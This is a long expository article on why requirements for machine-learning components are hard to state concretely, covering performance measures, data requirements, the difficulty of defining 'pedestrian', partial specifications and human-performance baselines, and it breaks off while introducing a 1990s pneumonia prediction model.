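# Why requirements for AI-based systems are hard to specify concretely: biased data, missing data and gaps in domain knowledge

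## What a concrete requirement is and how learning from data changes it

Requirements engineering is the part of software and systems development that involves working out what a system has to do and writing it down. A requirement is a statement of what a system must do or be, precise enough that someone can check whether the system fulfils it. A specification is the set of requirements that engineers build and test a system, or part of one, against. It often has a commercial role too, because a customer and a supplier who agree on a specification also agree on when the job is finished.

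Requirements engineering developed for software that people write by hand. Many systems now contain parts that learn their behaviour from examples, and engineers have found it hard to write checkable requirements for those parts. The examples may be biased, or may not exist yet when the customer wants a numerical target. The people who write the requirements may also know too little about the field where the system will be used.

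The international standard for requirements engineering, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), has a clause on the characteristics of individual requirements, which the vendor Modern Requirements summarises. The characteristics that cause the most trouble with learned behaviour are unambiguity, completeness and verifiability. A requirement is unambiguous if all its readers interpret it the same way, complete if it contains every threshold and condition they need, and verifiable if some procedure ends in a pass or a fail. "User-friendly", for example, is not verifiable. The vendor suggests replacing "increase website speed" with a requirement to increase the website's loading speed by one second. That is better, but a tester would still have to ask which page, on what connection, and averaged over how many visits.

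### From written rules to collected examples

A payment system might have the requirement "reject an expired card". A programmer can turn this into code almost word for word by comparing the date on the card with today's date and refusing the payment if the card's date has passed. Some details still need clarifying, since cards usually carry only a month and a year, and the shop and the bank may be in different time zones. But one sentence can settle each of these, and a tester can then write cases on either side of the expiry boundary and work out the right answer for each from the rule.

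"Detect pedestrians", as a requirement on a car's camera system, looks just as short. But the input is a grid of brightness and colour values, and no programmer knows a rule for picking out people from those values. (Who counts as a pedestrian is also unclear, but that is a separate problem.) Engineers therefore collect images, and people give each one a label, "pedestrian here" or "no pedestrian", which everyone then treats as the correct answer. A training procedure uses these images, the training data, to adjust a model's numerical parameters until its outputs agree with the labels as often as possible. The engineers then run the model on separate labelled images, the test data, and count how often it is right.

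Keeping test data separate from training data matters because a perfect score on the training data may mean only that the model has memorised them. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, point out that deep neural networks, the most common kind of model for images, easily fit their training data even when the labels are random.

Kuwajima and colleagues, at the car-parts maker DENSO, call the older way of working deductive and the newer one inductive. In deductive development, people state a general rule, refine it into particulars and code it. In inductive development, they start from particular examples and arrive at a general behaviour that nobody wrote down. Most real products mix the two. In *Software Engineering for AI-Based Systems*, Martínez-Fernández, Bogner and colleagues (2021) define an AI-based system as one in which at least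 one component uses AI, and note that researchers practically always mean a component that learns, not a set of hand-written expert rules. A driver-assistance system is typical, with a learned component that recognises objects and conventional code around it that works the brakes.

Learning from data changes what all of the qualities above depend on. The right answer in each test comes from a label instead of a rule, so the requirement is at least as ambiguous as the instructions the labellers followed. It covers only the conditions that appear in the examples. Checking the behaviour as a whole gives a rate instead of a yes or no. Heyn (2021) points out in *Requirement Engineering Challenges for AI-intense Systems Development* that people therefore consider the requirement for an object recogniser fulfilled as long as the recogniser reaches its promised accuracy, even though it sometimes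 misses objects that are there and reports objects that are not.

Specifications for conventional systems already contain rates, such as failure rates and response times for a given share of requests. In those systems it is usually clear what counts as a failure, and the number has a fairly plain meaning. For a learned component, choosing the number is difficult, and it is easy to choose one that a useless model can satisfy.

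### Accuracy, precision, recall and lift

Two small cases that show how this happens come from *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (2019), for which Vogelsang and Borg interviewed four data scientists for about an hour each. Two worked in research and had three to four years of experience. The other two worked in industry, one on cars (with more than 20 years of experience) and one in finance. The interviews followed a loose guide on how the participants elicit, document and test requirements. The researchers then coded the transcripts by theme and checked each other's coding. They chose data scientists because they currently prepare the data, make the design decisions and judge the results. They interviewed no customers or requirements engineers, so when the car specialist reports that "the customers don't understand the performance measures", that is one supplier's view of his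 clients.

In the first case, a program looks for errors in a set of records. Suppose 10% of the records contain an error. A classifier (a model that sorts things into classes) that always outputs "no error" is right about 90% of the records but finds none of the errors.

Here the usual measures give different results for the same classifier. Accuracy is the share of all records that the classifier gets right. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. Recall is the share of the real errors that it finds. The table shows all three for 1,000 records, 100 of which contain an error. The third classifier is invented for comparison.

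| Classifier | Errors found | False alarms | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no error" | 0 | 0 | 90% | undefined | 0% |
| Always "error" | 100 | 900 | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Imperfect but useful | 80 | 120 | 86% | 40% | 80% |

A requirement of "at least 90% accuracy" accepts the first classifier and rejects the third. It is unambiguous and anyone can verify it, but it gets the customer the wrong product. The data scientist who gave the example suggested recall as the better measure. But recall alone has the opposite flaw, because a classifier that raises an alarm for every record scores 100%. A usable requirement needs minimums for both recall and precision. Where to set them depends on what a missed error costs the customer's business compared with a false alarm, so Vogelsang and Borg want requirements engineers to ask about this rather than leave the choice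 of measure to the data scientists.

The second case is about how to read a number. A company wants to pick out women between 20 and 40, who make up 15% of a population, and a model does so with a precision of 60%. To a customer this may sound mediocre, with four alarms in ten being wrong. But picking people at random would give a precision of only 15%. Lift is the ratio of the two:

lift = precision ÷ share of the group in the population = 0.60 ÷ 0.15 = 4

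The model's picks are four times as likely to be right as random ones, which the car specialist called good. He preferred lift to precision because most people, in his experience, do not realise that precision depends on how common the group is. The dependence is easy to derive. Let *p* be the group's share of the population, *r* the recall, and *f* the share of people outside the group whom the model wrongly picks. Then

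precision = *r* × *p* ÷ (*r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

Suppose the model picks 150 people out of 1,000 and 90 of them belong to the group. Its precision is 60%, its recall is also 60% (90 of the group's 150 members), and *f* is 60 out of 850, or about 7%. If the same model is then used on a population in which the group makes up only 5%, its precision drops to about 31%. A supplier who had promised 60% precision would be in breach without having changed the model.

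Lift shows how a model compares with chance, but it still depends on the population. The same model's lift rises to about 6 in the second population. Precision cannot exceed 100%, so lift cannot exceed 1 ÷ *p*, and a required lift of 4 is impossible for any group that makes up more than a quarter of the population. Lift also does not measure recall. A model that picks only ten people, six of them correctly, also has a lift of 4 but misses 144 of the 150. Whichever measure the parties choose, the requirement is incomplete until it also names the population on which they will measure.

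### Requirements on the system, on the learned component and on the data

The numbers so far describe a model in isolation, but customers mostly care about how the whole system behaves. A car buyer, for example, wants the car to brake for people and not for shadows. These are requirements on the system, and the learned component is only one of the things that determine whether the system meets them.

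A requirement on the component could be a minimum recall for pedestrians within a certain distance. Meeting it doesn't guarantee that the car will brake in time, because that also depends on how the misses are distributed. If a detector misses 2% of pedestrians in single video frames, scattered at random, it will usually detect them in the next frame and the car will still brake in time. If the missed 2% are all people in wheelchairs, the car may not brake for them at all, even though the recall is the same.

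The third place for requirements is the data. Data requirements include what the data must cover and how people collect and label them. Vogelsang and Borg propose treating these as a new class of requirement, because in a learned component the data determine much of the behavior that source code determines in other software. But the car specialist they interviewed thought that data scientists could not usefully specify the data: "You could try, but it won't help." In this view, data scientists should make the most of the data they have.

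He has a point about records that already exist, since a specification can't change what a bank recorded ten years ago. But a data requirement can still give someone grounds to reject a data set or to pay for a new one. The finance specialist works under such a requirement. The rules for models that predict loan losses demand at least five years of data, which anyone can check. Other data requirements are harder to pin down. One of the researchers argued that the diversity of the examples is what counts, because a model learns little from a thousand near-copies and nothing from a single case of a disease. To verify diversity, though, a tester needs a list of the ways examples can differ, which has to come from somebody with domain knowledge (what people who work in the field know about it, written down or not). The other researcher named completeness, consistency and correctness as the main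 qualities of data. A short program can check whether all dates have the same format, but checking whether the dates are true is harder.

Kuwajima and colleagues go further and treat the test data as the specification. They note that developers currently collect data and then split it into a training set and a test set. The two sets resemble each other, but nobody has established how either relates to what the system will encounter in use. They propose that customer and developer first agree on the operating context (the conditions in which the system is to work) and derive from it what the test data must contain. The developers then build whatever training data they need to do well on that test. The test data thus correspond to the requirements and the training data to the design.

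Their example is a small table for a driving system. Of the test data, 40% should come from fine days, 30% from fine nights, 20% from rainy days and 10% from rainy nights. The model should recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles by day, and 85% of each by night. Separate targets prevent good results by day from offsetting poor results at night. If pedestrians are spread over the four conditions in the same proportions as the test data, these targets amount to recognising 88% of pedestrians overall. A requirement that asked only for 88% overall would also accept a model that recognises every pedestrian by day and 70% of them at night.

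This is probably the clearest account of what a concrete requirement on a learned component could look like, but Kuwajima and colleagues call it hypothesised and did not try it on a real project. Two conditions with two values each give four cells. Real traffic has far more conditions, so the number of combinations soon outgrows any test set. They also accept that test data cannot establish everything. A model may pass the test and still go wrong when disturbances too small for a person to see alter an image, and they want separate checks for that.

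Engineers also cannot fully verify a learned system before delivery. Vogelsang and Borg distinguish expected performance, which engineers can check right after training, from desired performance in operation, which they can assess only once the system is running. They would check expected performance on the training data, but test data are safer because models readily memorise the data they are trained on. The expired-card requirement has no such gap, because the shop runs the same rule that passed the test.

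### How much evidence there is for the difficulty

Complaints that such requirements are hard to write are common in the research literature. *How Mature is Requirements Engineering for AI-based Systems?* (Umm-e-Habiba, Haug and colleagues, 2024) collects them in a mapping study, which sorts research into categories without testing whether its findings hold. A search of paper titles returned 1,790 results. Removing duplicates left 795, and screening left 93. Checking the papers these cited, and the papers that cited them, added 33, for a total of 126 studies published between 2017 and July 2023.

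From these they identified 27 challenges in 9 categories. The specification category has the most types of challenge, with five. The first is "hard to specify requirements concretely", and the reasons for it include biased data, data that are not yet available when someone has to write the requirements, and a lack of domain knowledge. The category also includes legal and ethical rules, explainability, and functions that depend on the input data.

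The entry rests on seven papers. Vogelsang and Borg conducted four interviews, and Heyn draws on three use cases, discussions with project partners and one brainstorming workshop. As Umm-e-Habiba and colleagues describe the other five, four propose remedies. Hu and colleagues propose a way to specify and test requirements on machine perception, and Rahimi and colleagues a way to write domain concepts into a specification. Salay and Czarnecki propose types of specification that suit learned components, and Challa and colleagues a testing technique for data quality. The fifth, by Köhl and colleagues, is a conceptual analysis of explainability. People who propose a remedy normally begin by explaining why the problem is hard. Their explanation may well be right, but it is an argument rather than a measurement. Going by these descriptions, none of the seven studies was designed to measure how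 often projects run into the difficulty or how much it harms them.

Some of the mapping study's citations are also imprecise. It cites both Heyn and Challa and colleagues for its points about biased data and data that is not yet available. Heyn discusses the context of use and how to determine what quality and quantity of data a system needs, which is related, but makes neither point.

Specification's top position also doesn't show that it is the worst problem. The number of types in a category depends on how the reviewers divided them. For any single challenge, they list at most seven of the 126 papers. Counting mentions measures how many researchers found a problem worth writing about, not how severe it is, and problems that ruin projects can go unpublished.

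Other reviews report similar difficulties. Martínez-Fernández and colleagues covered 248 studies from January 2010 to March 2020, but only 17 dealt with requirements, compared with 115 on testing. They list four tasks that make specification hard: turning the problem into a specification, clearly stating the concepts the model should learn (here they mention domain knowledge), knowing how to measure a requirement, and making it clear enough to derive tests from. *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning-Based AI Systems* (Martins, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nine earlier reviews and again found data requirements and acceptance criteria (the conditions under which a customer accepts the product) among the recurring challenges.

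This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reviews draw on overlapping material. Two of the nine reviews that Martins and colleagues examined come from one team using one search string. Vogelsang and Borg's paper is one of the five from which Martínez-Fernández and colleagues took their challenges about requirements, so the 2021 survey and the 2024 mapping study both draw on the same four conversations.

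## Concepts that people recognise but cannot define, such as "pedestrian"

"Detect pedestrians" is hard to turn into a checkable requirement, even before anyone chooses a performance measure, because nobody can say exactly what a pedestrian is. Engineers train a component to find pedestrians because they cannot specify the task, but whoever has to show that the car is safe needs a written specification of what the component should do. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) point out this circularity in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*.

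ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for cars, relies on that specification. Engineers who follow the standard start from complete safety requirements, refine them step by step down to the code, and check each step against the one before. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) assessed which of the standard's verification and testing methods would still work without a specification or without an interpretable implementation. They gave a method one point if the standard recommends it and two if it highly recommends it. Without a specification, only about half of the points remain, even if people can understand the implementation. With a specification but an implementation that nobody can interpret, such as a neural network, 97% of the points for testing remain but only 26% for verification.

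They decided for themselves which methods still apply, so these percentages are expert judgements. They also give no figure for a component that lacks both a specification and a readable implementation, as a pedestrian detector normally does. Hawkins and Shahbeigi (2025) still begin their survey, *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems*, by warning that traditional approaches to safety requirements may not suit machine learning.

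### Repairing the dictionary definition

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from a working group of aerospace, rail and car engineers, starts with Merriam-Webster's definition of "pedestrian", "a person going on foot". This excludes people in wheelchairs. Writing "person" instead includes them, but then "person" needs a definition, and the dictionary offers "human". Each repair replaces one term with another, supposedly more basic one, and the process has no end point.

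The dictionary definition clearly excludes people in wheelchairs, which makes it wrong for a car. Delseny and colleagues concede in a footnote that one could call such a specification invalid rather than ambiguous. An engineer can fix it by adding "or using a wheelchair". A separate problem is that other cases may also need adding, such as a child in a pushchair, a road worker kneeling at a manhole, or a person who has fallen over. Each is easy to add once someone thinks of it, but nobody can tell when the list is complete.

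People on the project will rarely disagree about who is a "person", but the word is still hard to specify because it doesn't describe which patterns of brightness and colour in an image show one. Delseny and colleagues note that any definition outside mathematics is somewhat ambiguous, and that this causes the most trouble in tasks with a large gap between the word and the available data. Machine learning also does best at these tasks.

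They conclude that the data set has to count as part of the specification and meet the same standards of correctness, completeness and consistency as the written parts. Kuwajima and colleagues similarly proposed treating test data as the specification. Salay and Czarnecki object that a training set cannot replace a specification. A specification covers an unlimited number of possible inputs, while a training set, like a test set, covers only the examples in it. With either set, someone still has to decide whether to label the picture of the child in the pushchair "pedestrian", so the instructions for the people who label the images have to define the term.

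Sometimes engineers can avoid the concept. If the purpose is to keep the car from hitting pedestrians, Salay and Czarnecki suggest requiring it to detect obstacles of any kind. This requirement is stronger, since all pedestrians are obstacles, but easier to specify, because conventional programs can find obstacles with radar and laser sensors. Whether someone is walking or sitting no longer matters. The substitution works only if the more cautious car is still acceptable to use, and a car that brakes hard for a drifting plastic bag may not be. It also fails when the car cannot avoid hitting one of two obstacles, because the system must then identify which of them is a person.

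### What a partial specification can rule out

When the concept has to stay in the requirement, Salay and Czarnecki propose writing down as much of it as possible. They treat the component as a function *F* from inputs to outputs, and the specification determines which input-output pairs are acceptable. A specification is complete if every legal input has exactly one acceptable output, as with the expired card, and partial if some have several.

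For a classifier that answers yes or no, a partial specification can consist of two conditions on the input *I*:

- sufficient condition: if *I* meets it, then *F*(*I*) = yes
- necessary condition: if *F*(*I*) = yes, then *I* meets it

Their sufficient condition for "pedestrian" is an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing upright. Their necessary condition is that the object is less than eight feet tall. The table applies both conditions to some invented cases.

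| Object in the image | Standing body with all its parts? | Under eight feet? | Answer the detector must give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult standing in full view | yes | yes | pedestrian |
| Lamp post, 16 feet tall | no | no | not a pedestrian |
| Person in a wheelchair | no | yes | either |
| Large dog | no | yes | either |
| Mannequin in a shop window | yes | yes | pedestrian |

The conditions rule out a detector that overlooks adults in plain view or reports lamp posts, but they accept one that never reports anyone in a wheelchair. This is the general weakness of the approach, because the conditions that people can state with confidence settle only the cases that were never in doubt. Even these conditions can be wrong, as the mannequin shows. Salay and Czarnecki say only that they hold with high likelihood, and suggest adding constraints from context, such as that a pedestrian cannot be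 inside a shop window.

Checking the conditions is harder than stating them. In formal logic, the sufficient condition is that the image contains two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, and that these connect. To test this on an image, a program needs definitions of "leg" and "torso", which are no easier to write than a definition of "pedestrian". A long coat, for example, hides both. Salay and Czarnecki call this the grounding problem, after a related problem in cognitive science about how symbols get their meaning. The height condition has the same problem, since an image gives height in pixels and a program needs the distance to the object to convert that to feet.

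Salay and Czarnecki propose using a specification language that is closer to images than logic is. They point to a model that represents a body as a wire frame of movable parts, which other researchers had already used to detect pedestrians. Engineers train this model partly from examples, so the specification for a learned component would itself contain a learned component. Salay and Czarnecki accept this because people can look at the wire frame and understand roughly what it covers. That is an advantage over a neural network, but someone still has to test the wire frame on labelled images to find out whether it is right.

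Another type of partial specification does without a definition of the concept. An invariant is a change to the input that should leave the output as it was. If *g* is the change, then

*F*(*g*(*I*)) = *F*(*I*) for every input *I*

A detector's answer about whether someone is a pedestrian should not change when snow falls or the light fades, and a tester can check this invariant without defining "pedestrian". However, a detector that always answers "no" also satisfies every invariant of this kind, so passing these tests does not show that it can recognise pedestrians.

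Invariants also need limits. One of Salay and Czarnecki's examples is moving the contents of the image one pixel to the right. If the answer must never change under such a shift, it must also stay the same after a thousand shifts, by which time the pedestrian has left the picture (unless the image wraps around). The detector would then have to give every image the answer it gives to an empty one, which would make it useless. A usable invariant therefore has to specify how far the contents may move, or how much snow may fall, before the answer is allowed to change.

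Despite these gaps, Salay and Czarnecki suggest that engineers could use partial specifications throughout development to choose data, select a type of model, penalise violations during training, and catch implausible outputs on the road. They propose changing ISO 26262 to require the strongest partial specification of the behaviour, together with requirements on the data. The word "strongest" is awkward in a standard because nobody can prove that no stronger specification exists. The data would have to cover enough of the possible inputs, with riskier inputs better represented.

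### Comparing a data set with a map of the concept

To judge coverage, a tester needs a list of the kinds of pedestrian. *Toward Requirements Specification for Machine-Learned Components* (Rahimi, Guo et al., 2019) proposes getting this list from outside the project. The method is to extract a generally accepted, explicit description of the concept, then use it to find gaps in the data set and the trained model.

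One proposed requirement is that the detector shall detect pedestrians on foot, on a scooter and in a wheelchair. Berry quotes it in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, but cannot see how anyone would derive it from "a pedestrian detector", or why it is easier to verify than a requirement to locate pedestrians to within half a metre. The objection about verification seems too harsh, because a tester can collect pictures of wheelchair users and count how many the detector finds. Someone given only the word "pedestrian" might never have thought to do this. But the requirement still does not state what detection rate is needed, and it is complete only if there are no other kinds of pedestrian.

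Barzamini, Rahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Generalizability of ML-enabled Software through Domain Specification*, tried to automate the derivation. They searched Google's collection of digitised books for words that often occur within four words of "pedestrian". They kept the 135 terms whose general use in Wikipedia and Google News was most similar to that of "pedestrian", including "wheelchair", "blind" and "jaywalking". For visual knowledge, they took 52,010 images from five public data sets of pedestrians and people in general. One program identified the objects in each image, and another identified how those objects were related. This produced short statements such as "pedestrian carrying umbrella" and "pedestrian has-a wheelchair".

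Some of the statements are nonsense, such as "pedestrian has-a motorist". Others stretch the concept to include people riding motorcycles, whom few drivers would call pedestrians, because the procedure counted anyone labelled "man", "girl" or "person" as a potential pedestrian. The visual half of the map therefore describes people more than pedestrians.

To see whether the map was useful, Barzamini and colleagues started from CityPersons, a data set of 2,975 street images, and set aside 15% of it for testing. In the other four data sets they found 2,797 images with features from the map that CityPersons lacked, and they added 1,992 of these to the training data. They measured mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rises as a detector finds more of the labelled people, raises fewer false alarms and places its boxes more accurately. On the test images, a detector built on the ResNet-50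 network improved from 0.30 to 0.39, and one built on Darknet-53 from 0.15 to 0.27.

More training images usually help, whatever is in them, so they also trained the Darknet-53 detector with the same number of additional images picked at random. It scored 0.25, so random images alone produced ten of the twelve points of improvement. The remaining two may be due to chance, since there is only one score for each condition. The test set may also have favoured the map. It had about 841 images, which matches the 446 from CityPersons plus 395 that they had set aside from the map-guided additions. If the test set was made up this way, nearly half of its images were selected in the same way as the additional training images.

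These scores are averages over all the people in the test images, so they do not measure whether the detectors got better at detecting the kinds of pedestrian that had been missing. Barzamini's *A multi-level semantic web* describes a more focused test, in which the wheelchair was the only missing feature added. Pedestrian detection accuracy improved there too.

A map can also help audit a data set without training anything. In *CADE*, Barzamini and Rahimi (2022) argue that words like "complete" mean little in a data requirement until the data can be compared with something. They collected 51,963 documents related to pedestrians and 130,964 related to cars from online encyclopedias and web searches, and used a program to group them into 452 pedestrian topics and 920 car topics. They then ran an object detector over three driving data sets and searched for the detected objects among the topics.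 The data sets missed 60% of the car topics and 48% of the pedestrian topics. One of the missing branches covered people with walking disabilities.

That last finding is plausible and useful, and it agrees with an earlier inspection by Rahimi's group that found no wheelchair users in a common pedestrian data set. The percentages are much less informative, because many of the topics are not kinds of pedestrian or car. One missing pedestrian topic consists of words like "stochastic", "Brownian", "Markov" and "diffusion". Barzamini and Rahimi interpret it as people who walk about at random, but it looks like the random walk of mathematics. The car topics include films about cars and the workings of combustion engines. As a check on quality, five doctoral students in computer science marked which terms were relevant to their topics. They accepted 72% of the terms for pedestrians and 78% for cars,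 but they did not judge whether a driving data set ought to contain those topics.

The object detector is another source of false gaps. It reported 141 kinds of object across the three data sets, far fewer than the number of topics, and anything it could not name counted as missing. Barzamini and Rahimi acknowledge that poor training of the detector may explain some of the gaps. A detector with a larger vocabulary would probably leave fewer gaps for the same images. For now, a map like this is best treated as a list of suggestions to check by hand. A team might use it to notice that it had overlooked wheelchair users, but "cover 90% of the topics" would be a bad requirement, because a team could meet it by spending its budget on topics such as racing cars.

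### Human performance in place of a definition

A map of the concept does not help set the limits that invariants need, such as how much snow may fall before a detector is allowed to miss someone. Hu and her co-authors base these limits on human perception. If a change to an image does not affect what people see in it, it should not affect the detector's output either. People only need to recognise a pedestrian or a car for this, not define one.

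Hu, Salay and colleagues first proposed basing perception requirements on human performance in a position paper, *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*. They added random noise to a street photograph, at a level that a model of human vision classed as invisible. The object detector YOLO v4 then mistook a sign for a traffic light and found a car that it had missed in the original. Their requirement is that the detector must report the same objects before and after the change, so finding the car also counts as a violation, even though it was an improvement.

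The 2022 study turns the idea into requirements with numbers. To begin with, it needs a measure of how much an image has changed, and the settings of the editing software are a poor one. Brightening a dark photograph can make a car easier to see, while brightening a pale one by the same amount can make it disappear. Hu and colleagues therefore combine two existing measures of image quality. One of them estimates whether a person could notice the change at all. The other, visual information fidelity (VIF), is 1 if the changed image is as good as the original, lower if it is worse, and above 1 if it is better. The visual change Δ between the two images is

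Δ = 0, if the change is invisible or VIF is above 1

Δ = 1 − VIF, otherwise

The requirements come in two types. Correctness-preservation means that the model must be at least as accurate on changed images, up to some limit on Δ, as it is on the originals. To check this, a tester needs the right answer for every image. Prediction-preservation means that the share of the model's answers that stay the same, up to some limit on Δ, must be at least as high as it is for images that have hardly changed. A tester can check this without knowing the right answers.

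For frost on the image, the limits are 0.84 for correctness and 0.91 for prediction. To test the correctness requirement, a tester would add frost to a set of photographs, keep those with Δ up to 0.84, and compare the model's accuracy on them with its accuracy on the clean photographs. To test the prediction requirement, the tester would keep frosted photographs with Δ up to 0.91 and count how often the model's answer had changed.

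A small example from the paper shows how correctness-preservation and prediction-preservation can give different results. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, was tested on three photographs and two brightened versions of each. It classified one of the three originals and two of the six brightened versions correctly. Its accuracy was 33% on both sets, so it satisfied correctness-preservation despite being wrong two times out of three. It failed prediction-preservation because one of its six answers had changed, while none had changed among the three least altered images. Both requirements compare a model's results only with its own results on other images. A specification would therefore also need a minimum accuracy on the original images, because otherwise a model that always gives the same answer would pass both.

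### The experiment with 2,000 people

Hu and colleagues derived the limits from an experiment with about 2,000 participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. To choose which image transformations to test, they started from a checklist of hazards for computer vision and 50 transformations in common software. They judged 45 of the transformations relevant to safety, dropped those that could not vary continuously, and ended up with eight: frost, brightness, contrast, defocus blur, random noise, JPEG compression and two changes of colour.

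Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then said whether it contained a car. No participant saw two versions of the same image. With 1,000 pairs of images for each transformation and five people for each image, the main data set had 80,000 answers, half of them for originals. To set the limit in the requirement, the researchers sorted the pairs by Δ and used a statistical test to find the point where people's accuracy, or the consistency of their answers, dropped significantly.

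People were very tolerant of some changes and less so of others. The limit for accuracy was 0.48 for colour jitter but 0.98 for blur, so people could still recognise cars in blurred images that had lost nearly all their quality by this measure. For brightness, the paper gives two different pairs of limits, 0.8 and 0.86 in the text and 0.87 for both in the list of results.

Hu and colleagues also say that the limits do not carry over from one kind of image to another. The accuracy limit for frost was 0.84 on the first data set but 0.61 on a second with much smaller images. They do consider the limits reusable for new images of the same kind, because two random subsets, each with 60% of the images, gave curves similar to the full results. This is fairly weak evidence, since each subset was part of the data it was compared with. A carmaker would therefore have to repeat the experiment with images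 from its own cameras, and with pedestrians, because the participants judged only cars. Hu and colleagues put the viewing time at 1,000 seconds for each transformation, compared with 600,000 seconds to label a typical training set. Their figure counts only the time that the images are on the screen, but even several times as much would be practical.

They then tested 13 image classifiers, and none satisfied the requirements with 95% confidence. This sounds damning, but part of the explanation is the test itself. With random noise, the accuracy of ResNet50 fell from 99.53% to 99.08%, a gap of 0.0045. To allow for chance, the procedure adds 1.645 times the standard deviation of the gap, here 0.0061, and the total must not exceed zero:

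0.0045 + 1.645 × 0.0061 ≈ 0.0145

With a standard deviation of that size, a model would have to score a full percentage point higher on noisy images than on clean ones to pass. A model that is right on 99.53% of the clean images cannot improve by even half a point. The large deviation comes from testing in batches of only 50 images, so the result for ResNet50 reflects the batch size more than the model.

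Other gaps are too big to explain in this way. On the small images, a model called RLAT fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed within a range that made no significant difference to people. Existing benchmarks use a few fixed strengths for each transformation, which can cover too much or too little of the range that people tolerate. Hu and colleagues therefore argue that their method exposes weaknesses that the benchmarks miss, and they cite changes in the models' rankings as evidence. Some of these changes reflect only small differences between models. Under random noise, one model drops from first for correctness to second-last for consistency, but the six models' consistency gaps lie within 0.0013 of one another, much less than the standard deviation of 0.0045 that the researchers found for ResNet50.

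### When people are the wrong standard

These requirements also fail to cover wheelchair users, whom the dictionary definition excludes. A program can add frost or blur to any photograph and adjust the strength, but no such operation turns a walking person into a seated one. In the earlier paper, Hu and colleagues leave changes to a pedestrian's clothes and shadows that cover part of an object to future work. A detector could therefore give the same answers under all eight transformations and still miss every wheelchair user. A map of the concept is useful here because it lists variants that no filter can produce. A team could take the variants from a map and the limits on image quality from people, though none of these studies tried the combination.

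The human reference also depends on how the experimenters set it up. Hu and colleagues argue that a glimpse of 200 milliseconds allows a fair comparison with a machine, but drivers usually have longer to look. With more time, people would probably recognise cars in worse images, which would raise the limits and make the requirement stricter even though nothing about the road had changed. The requirement also does not apply beyond the point at which people start to fail. A detector that detects nothing in fog too thick for drivers would therefore be acceptable, although this may be when the car most needs a working detector.

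Berry applies the human standard to the task as a whole. Several people do the task, and the machine must match or beat their average recall and precision. Berry's examples are two programs that find stop signs in images. One collects training pictures, and people check its output. The other runs in a self-driving car.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 images contain a stop sign, and the program returns 400 images, 190 of them correctly. Its recall is 95% and its precision is 47.5%. This may be good enough for collecting pictures, provided that recall after people remove the mistakes is higher than when people do the whole job by hand. They would have to check only 400 images instead of 1,000. The same program would be dangerous in a car, because it would report a stop sign in 210 of the 800 images without one, or about a quarter. The car would keep braking when the drivers behind it didn't expect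 it, and nobody would be there to correct the program's mistakes.

The example supports Berry's main claim well, that a specification has to include the context of use as well as the measures and their thresholds. The thresholds are less well supported. Berry guesses that people would reach about 99% on both measures and says that this needs testing. Berry also argues that a program which equals people on both will cause no more accidents than they do. That doesn't follow, because a program can match people's average scores and still make different mistakes. It may miss the same partly hidden sign on every approach, in every car that runs it. Berry accepts that deciding whether a program meets such a specification is a matter of engineering judgement and not a plain yes or no. This gives up the verifiability that a requirement is supposed to have, and a customer and a supplier in dispute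 would have to argue over whose judgement counts.

Salay and Czarnecki remark that everybody is an expert at recognising pedestrians, which makes them an easy case in one respect. Other tasks are difficult for people. Berry describes a start-up developing software for life-critical medical decisions that involve more data than people can easily handle. The start-up has several programs with a precision close to that of people, but none finds more than half of the cases. The programs mostly find different cases, so Berry recommends running them all and combining the results. Two programs that each find half of the cases would together find three quarters if their successes were independent, and more if they overlapped less.

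Matching human performance is a low target for a task like this, and Berry would prefer 100% on both measures. But testing against a higher target requires a source of answers more accurate than people. Suppose specialists label the test cases and overlook some of the tumours (they may also disagree with each other). If a program finds an overlooked tumour, the finding is counted as a false alarm, and the program's measured precision falls because it did better than the specialists. To score the finding correctly, the tester needs an answer from another source, such as a biopsy or the patient's later history.

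## Domain knowledge that does not reach the people who build the system

A specialist who labels images gives the project an answer for each image, but much of what people in a field know never reaches the project as a clear answer. Sometimes nobody on the project asks them, sometimes they cannot put what they know into words, and sometimes two of them give different answers. Each of these problems leaves a different gap in the requirement.

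When developers don't consult practitioners, the requirement usually lacks a condition that any practitioner could have supplied. *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) describes a team in India that built a model to predict where poachers would strike. Once the model was in use, patrollers disputed the predicted locations, and the team then learned that most poaching attacks were missing from its data. Wildlife developers also found out too late where the water sources were, which areas were farmland, and whether a person in the records was a villager or a poacher. A requirement that the records cover known attacks in every patrol area would have exposed the gap before training. The patrollers were already short-staffed, so wrong predictions could have concentrated them in some areas and left others open to poachers.

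Asking experts is not enough when their knowledge is tacit. Breaux and Singhal (2026), in *The Impact of GenAI on the Future of Requirements Engineering*, use this term for knowledge that people do not pass on, for example because they don't realise they have it or struggle to express it. A nurse may see that a patient is getting worse before being able to say which signs showed it. The requirement then lacks a rule or a threshold, and another interview may not produce one. The nurse can often still judge cases, so the project falls back on labelled examples, as it does for concepts without a definition, such as "pedestrian". Research offers limited help here. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a mapping study, mostly collects methods, techniques and tools, and singles out only one paper for discussing the challenges of tacit knowledge.

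If experts disagree, a requirement can be complete and clearly worded but still have no correct answer to test against. Interviewing more experts may make this worse, since each one can bring a new opinion.

### The pneumonia model of the 1990s

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s in which several institutions examined whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals would admit the patients at high risk and treat the others as outpatients, which costs less and is safer for people at low risk. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one data set they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each of the patient's characteristics. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient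 who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5.

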